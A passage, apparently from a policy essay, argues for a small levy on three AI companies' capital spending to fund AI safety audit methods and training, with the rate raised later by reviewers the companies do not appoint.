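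This is a good reason not to collect $100 million for full audits straight away, because much of the money would go towards competing for the same few hundred people, and the audits would look more reliable than they were. It is a weaker objection to a levy itself, because standards, training and trials of new methods all cost money, and no company has much reason to pay for them alone.

A fund could start with a low rate and spend most of the proceeds on methods and training. A levy of 0.005% of the three companies' planned capital spending would raise about $25 million a year, roughly twice what the AI Safety Fund has had in total. The rate could then rise as independent reviewers found more of the tests reliable. To keep the companies from delaying the increase, the law would need to give the decision to people they do not appoint and set a deadline for it.
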